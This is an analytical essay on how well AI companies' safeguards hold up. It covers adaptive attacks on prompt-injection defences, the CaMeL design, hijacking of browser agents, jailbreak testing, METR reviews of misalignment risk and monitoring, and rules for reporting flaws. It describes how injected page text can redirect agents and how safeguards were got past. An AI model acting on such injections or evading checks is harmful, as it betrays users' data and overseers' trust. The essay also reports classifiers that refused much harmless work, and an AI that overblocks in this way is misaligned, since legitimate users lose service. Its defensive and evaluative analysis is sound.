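Like static jailbreak tests, the original tests were useful for judging how well defences stop attackers who only copy known attacks. But a score near zero predicted almost nothing about how a defence would perform against someone who studies it and adapts.

The retest doesn't show that Anthropic's or OpenAI's current products would fail as badly. The researchers had ample computing power and, for some attacks, access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have with a hosted product. Companies also combine several defences, retrain them and watch for attacks, whereas each of the twelve defences stayed the same while the researchers attacked it. Anthropic's browser tests use an attacker that adapts, which makes its 0.5% better evidence than its 0.08%. The Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, uses a collection of 1,130 attacks, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 probably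 understates how often an attacker targeting Opus 5 specifically could succeed.

OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer reveal much, and presents a stronger automated attacker as the remedy. In November PromptArmor, which sells protection against these attacks, announced a benchmark on which its attacks had succeeded against leading models from every provider (PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*).

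### CaMeL: limiting what the agent can do

Lang (2026) reports that OpenAI now thinks of prompt injection as social engineering directed at an agent instead of a person, much as an employer thinks about fraud. The employer trains staff to recognise suspicious emails, but also makes sure that no single employee can transfer a million dollars, a precaution that works even when the employee believes the email.

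In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, which applies the same idea to agents. Suppose the user now asks an agent to summarise the recipe page and email the summary to Ana.

1. A first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the page, summarise it, find Ana's address in the contacts, send the email. This model never sees the page.
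2. A second model reads the page and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't open a calendar, fill in a form or send anything.
3. Ordinary software, not a language model, runs the program. It labels every piece of data with its origin and with who may see it. The summary keeps the label "from the web page" wherever it goes.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might be that an address taken from a web page may not receive private data. If an action breaks a rule, the software stops it or asks the user.

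The hidden sentence about the calendar now has no effect on the calendar. It may completely mislead the second model, but the program has no step that reads appointments, and nothing on the page can add one.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the plan, and that data can't go where the rules forbid. This holds for any wording and any number of attempts, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. A detector that misses one injection in 200 will eventually let one through, and an attacker can find out which. To get past CaMeL, an attacker has to find a mistake in the rules or the software that enforces them.

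Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some of this loss is inherent in the design. If a user says "do whatever my landlord's email asks", the first model can't write the program, because the steps are in an email it isn't allowed to read. A browser agent has this problem constantly, since it usually has to look at a page to decide where to click next. CaMeL therefore suits an office assistant with a fixed set of tools much better than a browser agent like Atlas.

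It also leaves several attacks open. The page's owner can still corrupt the summary Ana receives, for instance by making the second model report that the recipe needs ten times as much salt. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that is too loose lets data out. If the rules are too tight, the software keeps asking for permission until the user approves everything without reading it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python, and that some of the language's features, such as error handling, make it hard to prove that no information leaks.

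*Operationalizing CaMeL* also explains why cruder limits are not enough, such as putting an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with only a few permitted connections. If email is one of those connections, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each email and where its contents came from.

### The limits that browsers already have

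Browser agents have simpler limits. OpenAI advises people to run its agent logged out of their accounts where they can, because an injection can't make the agent move money from a bank account it isn't logged in to. The agent also asks users to confirm purchases and emails. Anthropic's 2025 pilot let users choose which sites Claude could visit, and by default Claude asked them before taking high-risk actions.

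These limits are inconvenient, and companies have an incentive to loosen them. Anthropic says the side panel in its current Chrome extension has a default mode in which an automated check approves lower-risk actions and stops those that look unsafe. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the system blocks an action that doesn't match the user's request. This is probably a better check than a tired user clicking "yes", and it examines what the agent is about to do instead of searching pages for suspicious text. But a model still makes the judgement, so it can be wrong, and an attacker can look for cases where it is.

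Agents can also undo older security limits. Since 1995, browsers have followed the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A shopping site in one tab can't read the email in the next, but an agent that works across tabs can see both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) recounts how University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026. They found that in four of them, an injection on one page could use the agent to reach data from other sites. In those four, a rule that browsers had strictly enforced now depends on whether a language model follows the injected instructions.

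Limits enforced by software also have flaws. In July 2025, CAISI found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team first thought the holes were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product, but got past those protections by also hijacking the agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the full attack succeeded about 50% of the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on any website where the user was logged in. Programmers can permanently fix a hole like this once they know about it, but nobody has managed to do the same for a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in what it reads.

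### When the user is the attacker

Limits by design are harder to use against misuse, where AI companies use classifiers, than against hidden attacks. CaMeL works because one person is trusted, another is not, and the software can separate their words by source. In misuse, the untrusted person is the user. If an extortionist asked a CaMeL agent to break into a company's network, the first model would write a program for doing so, and the software would protect that program from interference by anybody else.

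Moreover, the harm in an injection is an action that the user didn't ask for, such as filling in a form on the wrong site. The software can block that action and still deliver the summary. When someone asks for a working exploit or instructions for making a nerve agent, the answer itself is the harm. Rules about where data may go don't help when the person who asked is the one who must not receive it. A classifier, the model's own refusal training or both have to judge the content, with all the uncertainty that the retest exposed.

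Part of the idea does carry over where the company can narrow what a product does, as Anthropic did with Claude Security. A company could also build a testing agent that connects only to systems whose owners have proved they control them, so an attacker couldn't get it to test someone else's system by falsely claiming permission. Both products give up some legitimate uses in exchange for a restriction that clever wording can't bypass.

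No such design exists yet for a general assistant that answers open questions. It is therefore fairer to criticize a company for using "only a filter" when its email agent relies on spotting malicious text than when it filters questions about pathogens, because the company could have restricted what the email agent may send.

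## How to tell a substantive safeguard from a cosmetic one

The complaint about "only a filter" is part of a wider argument against the companies' announcements:

1. The dangerous capability is still in the model.
2. People can get past filters and access tiers.
3. Companies profit from selling the capability and from appearing careful with it.
4. Their announcements therefore overstate how secure the products are.

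The premises are mostly true, but they don't establish the conclusion.

### Testing the sceptic's premises

For hacking and biology, the capability does remain. Anthropic sells it to verified customers as Mythos, and OpenAI sells the public a model it rates "Critical". This matters most if someone steals the parameters. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman called xAI's claim to be secure against motivated criminals very implausible. Stein-Perlman also noted that Anthropic had changed its security standard shortly before having to meet it. The new version excluded insiders who can get access to the systems that handle the parameters. Outsiders can often hack an insider, so the exclusion weakens protection against outsiders too.

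It is also true that people can get past the safeguards. By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But most security consists of barriers that someone can break at a cost. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing firm, rates safes by time. A safe door rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of work by skilled people with common power tools. The door is useful even though it may open in the 31st minute, because an alarm can go off and guards can arrive before then. Such a barrier works if

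time to break in > time to notice + time to respond.

For a hosted model, classifiers and refusal training make attackers take longer to break in, while monitoring and bans help the company notice and respond sooner. A company that reports only on its classifiers therefore leaves out how quickly it can detect and stop an attack.

AI safeguards are harder to defend than safes in one respect. A burglar has to stand in front of a safe and can open only one at a time, while someone looking for a jailbreak can work from another country, open a new account after each ban and publish the method. Once the method is public, anyone else can break in almost immediately. But an AI company can update its safeguards for all its customers at once, which a safe manufacturer can't do, so how fast the company finds and fixes jailbreaks matters as much as how long its safeguards take to break.

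AI companies have a clear commercial interest in appearing safe. A reputation for safety presumably helps to sell shares, and in November Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest share offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But safeguards also lose sales. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive Claude's classifiers are and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but sold none to the public until June, and Amodei thinks this delay lost it much of a lead of several months.

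Amodei was defending the company, and a shortage of chips may also have delayed the release. The sacrifice in biology is easier to believe, because Anthropic later removed about 85% of those blocks and admitted that it had blocked too much. A company can therefore profit both from announcing strong safeguards and from loosening them, since a wrongly blocked customer may buy from someone else. Claims that a company has loosened its filters without weakening them, such as Anthropic's claim for Fable 5.2, deserve particular scrutiny.

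AI companies have a motive to exaggerate their safety gains, but a sceptic can show that they do so only by comparing each announcement with the evidence behind it.

### Seven questions to ask

1. Which attacker and which harm does the claim concern? A safeguard can hold against long attacks and still give way on single questions, as Fable 5's did, so a claim about one kind of attacker may not apply to another.

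2. Who tested the safeguard, for how long, and could they adapt their attacks? Twelve published defences looked nearly perfect until researchers designed attacks around them, and most then failed over 90% of the time. Readers also need to know how much the testers could see and whether they had ties to the company. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out such details.

3. Did they test the version that customers use? UK AISI couldn't check GPT-5.5's final safeguards because OpenAI had sent it a misconfigured version. Faults can also persist after release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Laboratory tests of a classifier say nothing about the months in which it isn't working properly.

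4. How many harmless requests does it block, and whose are they? Anthropic's strictest prototype held off skilled attackers but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The company now advises developers to measure wrongly refused requests alongside harmful answers, as Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports. An average over all traffic isn't enough, so companies should also report the rate for biologists and penetration testers.

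5. What would the attacker use instead? When Claude refuses, Grok may answer. Stein-Perlman argues that a company only has to make sure its model is no more helpful to attackers than the open-weight, poorly protected and stolen models they already have. That is a fair test of one company's contribution, but like a relative severity scale, it can let every company off at once.

6. How soon would the company notice misuse, and what would the attacker have by then? Anthropic caught the espionage group of 2025, but only after Claude had extracted data from some of the victims.

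7. What result would have counted as failure? A company that decides this after the test can redefine success, and Anthropic's move from "universal" to "critical severity" jailbreaks makes its June and September results hard to compare.

We can make the same kind of estimate from hours of failed testing as from FAR.AI's 1,000 failed combinations. If every hour has the same chance of success, the thousand hours Anthropic reported in June are good evidence that a success takes at least 333 hours to find on average, a third of the testing time. But the estimate applies only to people with the same skill, tools and goal as the testers.

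### The cases compared

| Safeguard | Best evidence that it works | What got past it | Most important missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers, January 2026 | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Outside experts with automated tools, on a version without the probe | How long an attacker without inside knowledge would need |
| Grok's subscription limit | A fall in sexualised images, though a content block began the same day | Paying users, and free routes from the same company | Share of abuse from accounts that already paid |
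| Fable 5's cyber classifiers at launch | An automated attacker completed 5% of tasks, against 57% with Opus 4.8 | UK AISI, within hours for single questions | How soon Anthropic would notice misuse |
| Fable 5's repair after the shutdown | Blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time | Nothing published | Effort needed to find a different technique, before and after |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards | No universal jailbreak among FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations | UK AISI, in every round of testing | A retest of the final version by the same team |
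| GPT-6 Astra's refusals and account checks | Refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks written for older models | OpenAI's own automated search | Share of restricted accounts that belong to honest users |
| Anthropic's monitoring and bans | Ended the espionage campaign of 2025 | The same campaign, until Anthropic noticed it | Share of abusers caught, and how quickly |
| Restricted access to Mythos Preview | Partners could repair flaws before a general release | A Discord group, reportedly for two weeks | How often false applications succeed |
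| Claude Opus 5's browser safeguards | No successful attack in 129 scenarios | Zenity hijacked Claude's browser extension, model unknown | Tests by outsiders who adapt to this model |

The companies have much of the missing evidence in their own records and could publish most of it without telling attackers how to bypass the safeguards.

### A strong announcement and a weak one

Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 is among the strongest, but the company still answered only some of the questions well. It said its cyber classifiers mainly target long attacks and conceded that a determined state might steal the model. Outsiders tested the safeguards, and both UK AISI and an automated attacker could adapt their attacks. However, the best-known test was on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not on Fable 5.

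On false positives, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions but didn't break them down by profession. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which the system card compares with Mythos 5, so readers can work out what a blocked attacker would use instead. Anthropic gave no figures for how soon it would notice misuse. It did say that a universal jailbreak, or a collapse within a few days of expert attack, would count against its safeguards.

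This evidence supports the claim that Fable 5's safeguards make long cyberattacks much harder than Opus 4.8's did, but not the claim "made safe for general use", which doesn't specify an attacker or a harm.

On 8 January, by contrast, Grok's account told users only that image generation was "currently limited to paying subscribers". It did not specify an attacker or a harm, and it gave no test results. The limit applied to only one of several ways to generate images. There, it blocked harmless requests from all non-subscribers but did not block abuse by subscribers, and anyone it stopped could use the company's free app.

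X published no figures on how quickly it traced abusers and didn't say what would count as failure. xAI had no reliable count of harmful images in its separate app, so it could hardly have recognised a failure there. The block on sexualised deepfakes, which the companies say began the same day, was the more substantive measure.

### What outside reviewers found

Stein-Perlman's earlier review for AI Lab Watch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, dates from when companies still argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results, many of them high scores, but usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. The companies also failed to elicit their models' full abilities, so the tests understated the danger.

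By August 2025 these three companies and xAI accepted that their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and they relied on safeguards instead. Stein-Perlman thought some of the safeguards looked adequate when switched on, but couldn't tell whether they were always on. Anthropic's eleven-month gap suggests this worry was reasonable. xAI said it had "filters" without explaining them, and its model answered direct requests about making a nerve agent. These verdicts are now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI and Anthropic have since published far more, including tests that went badly for them.

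The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) was a broader assessment, in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI an F. The panel found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' conduct, and that safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. No company scored above a C+ for risk assessment, which includes outside testing.

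The index is less useful for judging particular safeguards. Its evidence collection ended on 3 June, six days before Fable 5 went on sale, and its grades also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military contracts. The panellists were grading plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival when they called a group of measures that included Anthropic's constitutional classifiers "entirely inadequate". That is a much more ambitious goal than keeping a novice from getting weapons advice.

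METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a different danger in October. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also judged, from examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

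The review doesn't assess jailbreaks, and METR calls it relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. It is still relevant to safety announcements in general. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be safe, even if the company keeps every safeguard in place. When an announcement says only that "the risk is low", readers can't tell whether that is because of the safeguards or the model's limited capabilities.

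METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI speeds up AI development beyond anyone's control. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates" how much development was accelerating, as quoted by KSL. In both reviews, people with access to private material accepted the company's main conclusion but found the situation somewhat worse than the public version implied.

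### Why outsiders struggle to check

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for their work on acceleration, but the company redacted the most important evidence before publication, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In a defence reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

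Both reasons are credible, but readers still can't tell whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. As a partial remedy, METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where they have to take METR's word.

The company also grants access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes John Strand, who owns a security firm, welcoming this as exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a company of this size and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell would still rather have them there, which seems right.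 Six people can uncover a serious problem, but if they find none, there could still be one in the material they had no time to read.

METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. One co-author of its November report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Mother Jones notes that METR disclosed this itself and would now require a person in that position to withdraw.

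Independent researchers who find jailbreaks have few formal ways to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a formal process for reporting jailbreaks that yield help with weapons. Both companies choose who may take part and require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

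Reporting a jailbreak also carries legal risk, because the researcher may be admitting to a breach of contract. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and their promises not to take legal action against well-meaning security researchers often don't clearly cover jailbreaks.

Companies have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they fix it, because attackers could otherwise use it immediately. That justifies a delay of weeks or months, which is normal for software flaws, but not permanent silence. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks shows that a company can manage with less secrecy. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biology or chemistry.

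Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company and publish how long repairs take. Buyers could then compare companies on figures the companies hadn't chosen. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a first step, a free tool called FLARE-AI that prepares one report for many recipients. When it launched in July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

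### Legal duties to be accurate

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits developers of the largest AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about the models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

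The duty covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it wouldn't cover a misleading claim about Grok's image filters. The law also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

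The law penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin criticised Anthropic for being the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main safety policy. According to thezvi, Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. Thezvi also notes that the federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law.

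Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with adversarial attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act contains no general ban on misleading the public about safeguards, so an exaggerated launch post falls mainly under European consumer and advertising law unless the company repeats the claim to the Commission.
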